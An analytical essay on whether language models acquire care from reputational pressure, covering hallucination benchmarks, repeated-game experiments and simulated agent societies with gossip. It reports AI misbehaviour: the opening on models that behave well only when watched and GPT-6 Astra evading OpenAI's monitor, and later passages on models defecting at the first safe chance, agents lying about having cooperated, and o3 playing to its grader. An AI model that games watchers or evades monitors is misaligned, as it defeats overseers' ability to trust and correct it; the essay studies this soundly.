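A person alone in a room usually knows that he is alone. A model has only the text in its context window, so it can mistake real work for a test or the reverse. If it can never be sure that nobody is checking, even a model that cares only about its image has reason to behave. OpenAI now monitors all use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, inside and outside the company, which leaves such a model few chances to act unseen unless it can get past the monitor. GPT-6 Astra sometimes got past it in OpenAI's adversarial tests, but the testers had mostly instructed it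 to try, so the results show what it can do and are much weaker evidence of what it would do unprompted.

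## Evidence from texts and training: what models take from authors with names to lose

During pretraining, before any training with a grader, a developer trains a model to predict a huge quantity of text. People wrote most of that text, and some of them had a lot to lose. A pharmacist who writes a handbook can lose her job over a wrong dose, so she checks the figure and adds a warning about children. A model that learns to predict her handbook learns to include such warnings when it writes doses. It may pick up some of her care in this way, although nobody can fire it. We can call it borrowed accountability when a model copies habits that people formed because they were accountable, without being accountable itself.

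A language model can learn to be careful from authors with reputations to lose only if concern for reputation changes what those authors write. The model also has to tell careful authors from careless ones, since its training text includes anonymous forum posts whose writers risked little. And it has to copy the careful ones when it answers a user.

### What a bad name does to authors

Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, tested whether a threat to reputation makes politicians more accurate. They studied 1,169 legislators in nine American states where the fact-checker PolitiFact had a local partner. Before the November 2012 election, they sent about a third of them, chosen at random, three letters about the damage a bad rating could do. According to Poynter (2013), the letters included the warning "Politicians who lie put their reputations and careers at risk".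 Another third got letters that mentioned only a study of accuracy, and the rest got nothing.

During the campaign, PolitiFact or the press questioned the accuracy of 5 of the warned legislators (1.3%) and 22 of the others (2.8%). Knowing about the study made no detectable difference by itself. The warned legislators got about as much press coverage as the rest, so they had not simply gone quiet, though they may have made vaguer claims. PolitiFact was watching all the legislators and the letters only reminded some of them, so the difference looks like discipline, but it rests on just 27 legislators whose accuracy was questioned. Nyhan and Reifler also tested only for a fall in criticism, and the main result would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance in a test that allowed for a change in either direction.

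Scientists also lose citations when their reputation is damaged. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) studied scientists who had a paper retracted. Citations to their earlier, unretracted papers fell by about 10% compared with those of similar scientists. Eminent scientists lost more than others after misconduct, but not after honest mistakes. Readers are screening here, because they trust the rest of a scientist's work less after a retraction. This gives scientists a reason to be careful, but the study doesn't measure whether it makes them write more carefully.

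Text can be careful for reasons other than its author's concern for reputation. Editors and referees remove errors before publication, and developers often filter their training text for quality. Wikipedia's contributors mostly use pseudonyms, and much of its accuracy comes from contributors correcting one another. So even if a model copies careful text, the care may come more from people who corrected or removed bad writing than from authors protecting their reputations.

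### Telling reliable sources from unreliable ones

The early evidence that models can distinguish sources is from 2023, and the models studied were tiny by today's standards. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggested that a model groups authors into types. The BBC and the New York Times have similar styles and agree on many facts, so a model that predicts text from both might learn a general "truthful" type and apply it to new subjects.

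They tested this on a model called Alpaca, using questions that invite a popular misconception, such as whether blood type affects personality. At first, 39% of its answers were true. After training on correct answers to some of the questions, 74% of its answers to the others were true, although the subjects were unrelated. Training on false answers reduced the figure to 10%. Training on ordinary quiz questions didn't help, so the model had learned more than how to answer questions. But it may have learned something simpler than truthfulness, such as answering "no", which is often correct because many of the questions rest on a false assumption. On a second set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

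Joshi and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on arithmetic by invented authors. Each operator symbol had a right meaning and a wrong one, so combining 3 and 2 might give 5 for one author and 1 for another. When some authors were right about nearly every symbol and others about hardly any, the model predicted that a reliable author would also be right about a symbol he had not used in the training data. When each author was right about some symbols and wrong about others, the model could not generalize in this way. A model can therefore learn what reliable authors have in common only if the same authors tend to be reliable across subjects. That is plausible for a newspaper with a reputation to protect, but less so for a physicist who also writes about diet.

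A model may also learn more from a source that has been right before. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, trained a model on statements that gave famous people code names, for example that "xyz" means Cleopatra. Each statement carried one of two tags made of random letters. Questions and answers elsewhere in the training text agreed with all the statements under one tag and contradicted all the statements under the other. The researchers then trained the model on new code names under both tags, with no answers to check them against. The model later answered questions about a new name better if the name had come with the reliable tag.

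In another version, each tag was accurate 95% of the time. The model absorbed false statements under the reliable tag more than true ones under the unreliable tag. This is a form of screening, in which a source's record affects how much the model learns from it. The effect was small, though, and the data were artificial. On one test, statements under a new tag did better than those under the reliable one, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why.

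The address of a real web page is something like a tag. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's address before its text for the first 90% of pretraining and left it out for the rest. Averaged over ten tests, their model did as well as an ordinary model trained on 50% more text.

They could then steer the model by putting a web address in front of a question. On a test of common sense, it got 61% right with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, 54% with that of 4chan, an anonymous message board, and 55% with no address. Putting Wikipedia's address first also made the model's writing less abusive.

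The model had evidently learned that different sites contain different kinds of writing, but this may have little to do with reputation. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also helped, even though a nonexistent site has no reputation to lose. Scrambled addresses helped in training too, which suggests that addresses are useful mainly for showing which pages come from the same site. Labels can also do harm. Using artificial text, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt, though they caught up with longer prompts.

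None of these experiments varied what the authors had to lose. They make it plausible that a model can pick out careful writing and imitate it, but they don't show that the authors wrote carefully because they feared for their reputations.

### Who stands behind the answer

Some philosophers would say that a model reproduces only the style of an accountable author. Charles Peirce held that anyone who asserts something becomes liable to a penalty if it is false. Robert Brandom added that an assertion lets listeners repeat the claim and refer anyone who challenges it back to the speaker. When a pharmacist writes that a dose is safe, a nurse can rely on her word and hold her to it, but the nurse can't hold a model to anything if it produces the same sentence. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue in *AI Assertion* that even a language model trained to be correct does not assert anything,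 because the people who talk to it cannot sanction it.

One reply is that someone else can take responsibility for what a model says, and Butlin and Viebahn discuss using AI to make assertions on a person's behalf. A shop can be answerable for the price list in its window even though the list itself can't be. Likewise, a bank that lets a model quote its mortgage rates can honour the rates the model quotes, whether or not a court would make it do so.

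The reply works better for the bank than for the developer of a general chatbot, which can't check in advance what the model will tell millions of people about every subject. The developer could vouch for an error rate, as a manufacturer does when it guarantees light bulbs. But chat companies commonly tell users that the model can make mistakes and that they should check important answers, which comes close to refusing to vouch for any particular answer.

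If a company does accept responsibility, the company rather than the model has a reason to be careful, and it can act on that reason by changing how it trains the model.

### Guessing when the answer is unknown

An author with a name to lose avoids stating facts she doesn't know. If models had inherited this habit, they would decline to answer when they didn't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, measures this with factual questions from fields such as law, health and engineering. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the firm's "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers a model gives divided by the total number of its wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

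The rate varies widely among the leading models. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

A high rate doesn't necessarily mean a lot of wrong answers, because a model that knows more has fewer occasions to guess. The table shows roughly what four models would do with 100 questions, based on the firm's published scores. The Gemini models ran at high effort and the Claude models at maximum effort. Because of rounding, one row adds up to 99.

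| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or answered in part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 |

When Argon gives a full answer, it is right about 96% of the time, compared with 79% for Opus. Fable guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, but it still makes fewer errors than Opus because it answers more questions correctly.

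Whether guessing is a fault depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable scores 67 points to Argon's 46 if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but only 19 to Argon's 38 if it does five times as much harm. The pharmacist is in the second situation. A contestant in a pub quiz has more reason to guess than in either, because he loses nothing by guessing wrong.

### Inherited habit or later training

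Inherited care is a poor explanation for a spread from 4% to 59%. Developers keep most details of their training text secret, but they all draw heavily on the public web, so their models should have inherited fairly similar habits. A single model's rate can also vary with its effort setting, which changes how much work the model does before it answers but has no effect on its pretraining data. Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort, but Artificial Analysis lists it at 4% at medium effort.

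Google's models have also changed quickly. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro led the ranking with a net score of 13 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), though hallucination rates remained high. Less than a year later, Gemini 4 Argon scored 46 on a version of the test with the easiest questions removed. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's gains on Artificial Analysis' broader index partly to fewer hallucinations. Google may have changed its pretraining text as well, but people's writing on the web can't have become that much more careful in a year.

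A low rate also doesn't require a model to have absorbed much from careful authors. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion weights, had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis. A model that declined every question would score 0%.

Imitating careful authors may even encourage guessing. A biographer who doesn't know when a minor poet was born looks the date up or leaves it out, and hardly ever writes that she doesn't know. Her text includes the dates she checked but doesn't show where she left one out. A model trained on many such biographies learns that a date belongs in the sentence, and will tend to supply one even when it hasn't learned the right one.

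Later training can correct this or make it worse, depending on how the grader scores a wrong answer compared with no answer. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing averages 0.3 points and declining earns 0, so training favours guessing. If a wrong answer loses 1 point and declining still earns 0, guessing averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so training favours declining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most of the tests developers care about use the first rule, and so reward bluffing.

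Later training still depends on what the model learned in pretraining. In the sums experiment, Joshi and colleagues could read both the right and the wrong answer from the model's internal activity, whichever author it was imitating. Later training might therefore only have to change which answer the model gives. That would help with popular myths, where the pretraining text included both the myth and the correction. It wouldn't help with the poet's birthday if the model never learned the date, because the model would then have to detect that it lacks the answer.

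Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess, not why, so the case for later training is indirect. But later training fits the evidence better than care inherited from human authors does, and it implies that guessing depends largely on what developers reward. A developer that worries more about a reputation for making things up than one for unhelpfulness can penalise wrong answers more heavily. Public rankings may add to that worry, but they haven't had the same effect on every company. OpenAI's rate rose from 50% to 59% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, after Google had shown that a leading model could get down to 4%.

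## Experiments with language models in repeated games: known endings and longer memory

An experimenter can use the prompt to tell a language model how many rounds are left and what the results have been so far. If models respond as the theory of reputation assumes, they should cooperate less in a round they know is the last, and more when they have a record of past conduct.

### The tenth round of ten

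In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of these were cooperation games, including a prisoner's dilemma with exactly the traders' payoffs. The prompt gave the rules, the results so far, the current round and the total number of rounds. It labelled the moves with neutral letters, such as J and F, so that a model could not just choose the word "cooperate".

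Nine of the larger models played only against scripts, such as tit-for-tat or a player that always defects, and met each script once per game. The other 16 also played one another. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated in ten-round games, averaged over games and opponents.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 65% | 56% |
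| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | Under 1% |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games in each of the first nine rounds, but never in the tenth and last. The Gemini 3 models' written reasoning often mentioned trust and reputation before the last round, then turned to strategy and defection. They behaved much like Ruth in Kreps and colleagues' model, who acts like a tit-for-tat player while enough swaps remain. This is also discipline in the sense used here, because Gemini behaved better while its opponent could still respond. Gemini had no memory outside the prompt and nothing to lose after the game, so a future described in text was apparently enough to discipline it.

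GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated. Even after its opponent cooperated, it did so only 2% of the time, so it wasn't retaliating. This is consistent with backward induction, which leads to defection from the first round, but also with ignoring future rounds and always picking the move with the higher immediate payoff.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of its last rounds, slightly more than in the round before. Several of the scripted opponents defect often, which probably lowered the figure. Over all rounds, Opus cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and under 5% of the time after its opponent had defected. At those rates, it would cooperate in 57% of tenth rounds if about three in five opponents had cooperated in the ninth, so it seems to have played the last round like any other.

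In the first nine rounds, Opus and Gemini 3 Pro both usually returned cooperation and seldom forgave defection. A partner who had seen only those rounds would have had trouble telling them apart, so their records would have been a poor basis for screening them before the tenth round, the only one in which they behaved completely differently.

### Why a model might cooperate at the end

The prospect of later rounds can't explain why Opus cooperated in the tenth and last round. Something in its weights must incline it to cooperate even then, and the most likely source is training. Opus probably noticed that the game was ending. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, cooperated less in the last round when it reasoned before answering, and Sonnet 4.5's rate nearly halved.

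It is harder to say what kind of disposition this is. Affonso suggests that Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, and Opus's written reasoning in the last round does mention fairness and mutual benefit. But Affonso acknowledges that the design can't rule out that Opus followed a familiar strategy without recognising the last round as different. Opus may also have behaved well for whoever would read the transcript, much as the late copy of o3 did for its grader. The paper's sample prompt lists the points but doesn't tell the model to maximise them, so a model that passed up 2 points at the end wasn't failing at any task it had been given.

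To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the model's goal and whether it expected anyone to see the result. Affonso planned versions with other goals and cover stories but did not run them at scale.

Affonso also links the cooperation to constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models using a written set of principles. That is plausible, but the companies' training differs in many other ways, and comparing finished models can't show which difference led to the cooperation.

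### Changes between generations

Cooperation over all rounds fell across OpenAI's Mini models, from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 39% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% for GPT-5 Mini. It rose across Google's Flash models, from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Neither trend held across the developer's full range of models. Among OpenAI's larger models, GPT-4.1 cooperated 54% of the time, GPT-5.3 23%, and GPT-5.4 48%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro.

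GPT-5 Mini cooperated about an eighth as often as GPT-4o Mini, and defection rose from half of all choices to 94%. A business that upgraded from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would unpleasantly surprise suppliers who had got used to a cooperative purchasing agent. Affonso mistakenly warns that the upgraded model would defect 33 times as often. That figure compares how often GPT-4o Mini and the even smaller GPT-5 Nano cooperate.

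Two versions of a model can also have similar average cooperation rates but behave differently in the last round. Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 69% and 71% of the time overall, but 32% and 59% of the time in the last round. A customer who relied on the earlier version's record would have underestimated how often the later one cooperates at the end of a game.

### Stated horizons

Affonso always stated a fixed ending, so these results can't show whether an uncertain ending would have made a model more cooperative. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) repeated Dal Bó's experiment on fixed and random endings with six older models. Like people, the models cooperated more when they might meet again, but they adapted less than people do to changes in the game.

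Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six smaller models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with half a billion to 32 billion weights. Groups of four copies of the same model played a public goods game for ten rounds. Each copy had 20 tokens a round, and every token it put into the pool gave each of the four players 0.4 tokens.

Only the instruction-trained version of the largest model responded to what the prompt said about when the game would end. It contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the prompt gave a chance of another round than when it gave a fixed ending. But when the prompt announced the last round, the model still contributed its usual amount at every temperature (the setting that controls how random its output is) except one. Teo treats the exception as noise.

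When Teo asked the model directly, it offered about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each extra token that the other players gave on average, much as people do. But over a whole game, the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size, while those of the human players Teo used for comparison fell by about 0.9 tokens a round.

Teo concludes that the largest Qwen model associates open-ended games with cooperation but does not reason back from the end. A model can therefore cooperate in the last round because it does not reason this way, which is one of the rival explanations for Opus's behavior. Teo suggests that backward induction may appear only in models larger than these. Gemini 3 Pro's behavior is consistent with that suggestion, although the two experiments also used different games and prompts.

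Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, ran 15-round prisoner's dilemmas without telling the models when the game would end, and cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% throughout. They first compared this with the defection that theory predicts when players know which round is last, but withdrew the comparison in a corrected version because the models didn't know this and so couldn't reason backward from the last round.

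### Longer histories

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, kept the stated future the same and varied how much of the past a model could see. They used seven models with publicly available weights, each playing copies of itself in four games:

- a prisoner's dilemma;
- a public goods game with three players;
- a trust game, in which a player can double its points by cheating a partner who cooperates;
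- the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. If the claims differ, both players receive the lower one, but the lower claimant gains 2 extra points and the higher claimant loses 2. Claiming 5 counts as cooperation.

The prompt instructed each model to maximise its long-run total and stated a 99% chance of another round. Games lasted up to 500 rounds. The prompt listed the results of the latest 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The table shows how often models cooperated in six of the 28 combinations of model and game.

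| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3% | 93% | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | Under 1% | 51% | 33% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 15% | 38% | 39% | 35% |

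Cooperation was usually low when models saw no history and rose sharply once they could see one or two past rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations, it was lower with 80 rounds of history than with two, and in the other ten it stayed high throughout. The drops ranged from GPT-OSS-120B's collapse in the trust game to three points for Mistral-7B. A model could also be steady in one game and collapse in another. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, people also cooperated most with a short history, though the longest history tested was four past meetings.

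These results count against the idea that more memory would restore the pressure of reputation. A model given 80 rounds of history also has the latest two, so it could play as it did with the shorter history. Since it plays differently, the older rounds must be changing what it does.

### Why longer histories lowered cooperation

In one test, Liu and colleagues showed one copy of a model two rounds of history in a trust game and showed another copy in the same game 80 rounds. In all five models tested, the copy with the longer history cooperated less, by 10 to 28 percentage points, although it had the more cooperative partner.

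Long prompts might confuse a model whatever they contain, so the researchers also kept the trust game's history at 80 rounds but replaced all but the latest two with invented records of mutual cooperation. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rose from 7% to 97%, and Gemma-3-12B's from about 10% to 84%, though Mistral-7B's rose only from 35% to 45%. When the researchers left 40 real rounds in place, most of these gains disappeared, so length alone can't explain the decline.

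All five models also cooperated more when their memory held two real rounds and 78 invented rounds of good conduct than when it held the two real rounds alone. So a long memory can help if it contains good conduct. It hurts cooperation once the copies defect, because each defection stays in view for up to 80 rounds and gives both of them a reason to defect again. The test also shows that a forged record can lead a model to cooperate more.

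Liu and colleagues then found that as histories grew longer, words about trust and cooperation became rarer in the models' written reasoning, while words about risk and betrayal stayed about as common. To test whether thinking about the future supports cooperation, they trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 passages of reasoning from the public goods game, chosen for their focus on long-term benefits. With an 80-round history, the model's cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game. It also rose from 17% to 96% in the traveller's dilemma, which was not part of the training.

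But 98% of passages with this kind of reasoning ended in a decision to cooperate. The training may have taught Mistral to cooperate rather than to think ahead, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule this out. Playing the trained model against a partner that always defects could test this, because a player that thinks ahead should soon stop cooperating.

In the last test, the models had to give their move without reasoning first. With an 80-round history, Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in the trust game rose from 7% to 100%. Liu and colleagues think written reasoning makes the problem worse because models use it to list old defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

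The evidence for this is weaker than that example suggests, because the main comparison uses only the game in which removing reasoning helped each model most. Even in its best game, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate rose only from 4% to 9%. Gemma-3-12B did worse without reasoning in some games. With an 80-round history and no reasoning, it always cooperated in the traveller's dilemma but almost never in the public goods game, where it had cooperated 53% of the time with reasoning. Its choices were much the same with most of the shorter histories, which looks more like a fixed habit in each game than forgiveness.

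### From game points to deployed agents

One clear example is enough to show that a behavior is possible, and these experiments provide several. A model can behave well while its prompt describes a later round and stop when it doesn't. It can also build a good record and then defect at the first safe opportunity. Giving a model more memory can make it less cooperative.

The percentages are much less likely to carry over to agents doing real jobs. A model may recognise the prisoner's dilemma from its training text, no matter which letters are used for the moves, and few real jobs come with a list of payoffs. The opponents in the experiments were mostly scripts or other models, whereas a purchasing agent deals with suppliers who can phone the company that runs it if they feel cheated.

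Instructions also strongly affect whether agents cooperate. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. When prompted to consider only the current round, the copies settled on the selfish equilibrium. When told that there would be ten rounds and that everyone would save money if all the bids fell in proportion, they lowered their bids and came close to the best joint result. Deployers write such instructions, so an agent's conduct near the end of a contract may depend as much on the deployer as on the model.

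Even rewording a prompt can change the result. In a bluffing game that Pechon-Elkins and Chun studied, new wording raised GPT-4o Mini's rate of bluffing from 8% to about 65%, but left Claude Haiku's near 59%. They also found that a limit on answer length had made some models return nothing. The scoring software had silently replaced these blanks with fixed moves, so part of the apparent strategy in their first version came from the software.

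Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since Affonso's tests, and those tests give little reason to expect the newer models to play like the older ones. A business that wants to know how its purchasing agent will behave at the end of a contract would do better to test that agent, for example by giving it the same order twice, once with a note that no more orders will follow.

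## Simulated societies of language-model agents: reputation, gossip and punishment

A purchasing agent that deals with one supplier for years can keep its own record of that supplier. If it deals with a new supplier every week, it has to rely on what others report. To test whether shared records pressure language models to follow norms, researchers build small societies of agents, give each agent a lasting name, and let the others see some of its past actions.

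An early example is *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024). Its agents played a version of the donation game and could see how a partner had treated others. The most successful agents in each generation survived, and new agents drew on the survivors' strategies. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned the most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. When agents could also spend resources to punish one another, only the Claude societies gained from it.

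All three models had the same kind of record, so the record wasn't enough by itself. Claude's success isn't good evidence of discipline either, because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, the game had a fixed length, so cooperation was not an equilibrium for agents that cared only about their own points.

### Reputation compared with other remedies

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reputation with other ways of making it in a player's interest to cooperate. It used the four kinds of game from Liu and colleagues' experiments on memory. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each player was prompted to maximise its own points. In the table, 0 is what players earn if they all defect, and 1 is what they earn if they all cooperate fully.

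| Arrangement | How it works | Average score | Score after successful models spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Players meet once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same players keep meeting and see the last three rounds | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Simple record | Partners change every round, and players see a partner's last three rounds | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Extended record | Players also see what the partner's past partners had done, and so on | 0.23 | Not calculated |
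| Mediator | Players can hand their move to a mediator with published rules | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | Players agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 0.80 | 1.00 |

For the last column, the researchers simulated users who gradually switch to whichever models earn most. This switching eliminated the few cooperative models when there was no arrangement, but the uncooperative ones when there was repetition, a mediator or a contract.

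A contract changes the payoffs directly. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. If the players agree that a lone defector must give the cooperator 2 points, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. The contract doesn't depend on reputation, but something has to enforce the transfer. In *CoopEval*, the software did so automatically.

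Records should also have been enough to sustain cooperation. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so players could expect four more. Cheating in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 point once and, if later partners punish it, loses 1 point in each later round. Tewolde and colleagues prove that every arrangement in the table except the first can support full cooperation among selfish players if they expect a long enough future, and that the expected future in these games was long enough.

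The models punished bad records but didn't reward good ones. When they could see that a new partner had defected in the previous round, they defected 80% to 100% of the time. But they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record, so a player had little reason to build a good record. Bad records also appeared quickly, since every model except Gemini defected in at least half of its first rounds in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma.

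In extra tests with the prisoner's dilemma, the record systems worked better when another round was less likely. Theory predicts the opposite, so this is further evidence that discipline was weak. The researchers call the result counterintuitive.

The score was lower with the extended record, although the margins of error overlap. The extended record should have helped, because it shows whether a past refusal was fair, as when Anna refused to help Dan, but models may not agree about which refusals are fair. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 older models a set of 43,200 scenarios in which one person helps or refuses another, and asked whether the first person now deserved a good or a bad name. Nearly all the models approved of helping good people and disapproved of refusing them, but they disagreed about refusing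 bad people. Most fell between image scoring, which counts such a refusal against the person who refuses, and the standing rule, which excuses it. Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

Pires and colleagues then simulated populations of people who judged one another by each model's rule. Llama's rule produced the most cooperation when everyone shared one set of reputations, but almost none when people formed their own opinions. If Clara thinks well of Dan and Anna does not, Clara will think badly of Anna for refusing to help him, and the disagreements multiply. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which was close to image scoring, produced only moderate cooperation, but cooperation fell much less when opinions differed.

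The players in *CoopEval* saw only what others had done, so each had to judge that behaviour for itself. Six players with different training or configurations may well have judged it differently.

### Public gossip

Gossip can give a community a shared opinion of each member. Zhu and colleagues had agents play a donation game in which, after each turn, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from approving to disapproving. Before each move, an agent received all the messages so far and a record of its own dealings, and wrote a reflection on how to serve its long-term interest. The table shows how often agents cooperated when the game had no stated end, averaged over five runs. All the agents in a society used the same model.

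| Model | Type | Without gossip | With gossip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (thinking) | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (non-thinking) | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |

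The three lowest figures in the last column varied a lot between runs. Some of those societies may have settled into mutual defection, which is also an equilibrium.

Part of the effect comes from agents cooperating to protect their reputations. When the game had a known last round, the reasoning models, unlike some of the chat models, mostly refused to cooperate. They also cooperated less when the prompt told them to give less weight to later rounds. The agents could gossip in all these games, so the difference came from what they expected to gain from a good reputation.

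Cooperation dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the gossip messages with a 0 or a 1, unless they also told the agents which number was good. Even then, several models did worse than with full messages. Written comments can give the reasons for a refusal, which may be partly why gossip did so much better here than records did in *CoopEval*. But the two experiments differ in other ways. Agents running on the same model probably judge one another alike, and Zhu and colleagues' agents had more reason to care about the future, because the next round counted for 99% as much as the present one.

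Gossip also worked against some bad actors. The researchers added an agent that always defected and never posted anything, and the others helped it less and less as word spread. In another test, two attackers always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still ended up better off than the attackers. An agent that has just helped someone has reason to distrust anyone who posts that it refused. When donors could post reports about themselves, the stronger reasoning models mostly told the truth. Some weaker ones defected and claimed to have helped, and earned less in the long run.

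Unlike the agents in these games, the 20 GPT-4o Mini agents in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) could drop partners they didn't trust. They also rated one another and passed on gossip. Some had public-spirited profiles and others had selfish ones. By the end, agents cooperated 93% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, compared with 9% in societies without the reputation system. The figures were 85% and 19% in a scenario about saving energy, and 98% and 17% in one about investment.

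Gossip contributed little to this. Cooperation fell by only two to four percentage points without gossip, but fell to between 26% and 46% without the ratings. Agents that can meet the same partners again and drop bad ones may not need much information from others. However, under the reputation system, each agent also had to describe its own reputation after every encounter. Writing about its reputation may itself make a model cooperate, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

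In the energy scenario, about 90% of the gossip was positive, whereas the Ju/'hoansi criticised one another far more often than they praised. Agents that pass on mainly good news give one another little warning. The tone of gossip seems to depend on the model, since Zhu and colleagues' reasoning models usually criticised defectors, while their chat models tended to describe a defection neutrally.

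### Reputations that agents form from memory

Agents also form opinions of one another without a reputation system. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 play Avalon, a party game about hidden loyalties. In the five-player version, three good players try to complete missions, and two evil players try to sabotage them without being caught. After each game, the software revealed who had been on which side, and each agent wrote notes about the others to use in later games.

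Language-model agents played 50 games under the same five names. The notes from the first 20 games described Alice with words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" 76 times, and Eve 29 times. In the other 30 games, the two players with the best reputations got 46% more places on mission teams than the two with the worst.

These reputations changed the agents' choices but should have been almost useless for screening. All five agents ran on the same model, and the software assigned sides at random before each game, so Alice was no more likely than Eve to be good in the next one. Alice's reputation may only reflect being on the good side more often in the early games, since the notes hardly ever called an evil player "straightforward". In game 35, one agent, Bob, warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

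Memory may have helped the good side a little by showing how each player tended to behave in each role. In matched sets of 60 games, the evil side won 40 with memory and 48 without it, a difference that could be chance. Evil players also learned to build trust within a game and then exploit it, which resembles exit fraud. At medium or high reasoning effort, they let early missions succeed before sabotaging a later one in 9 of 12 games. At low effort, they did so in none of the 6 comparison games and in 36% of a larger set. These samples are small.

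Past interactions were not very informative in Avalon, but *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which they were. Six copies of a model each received one passage of text, and the same two copies always got the passages needed to answer the question. The copies consulted one another and revised their answers three times. A separate program, rather than the language model, chose whom each copy consulted, based on how well earlier consultations had gone.

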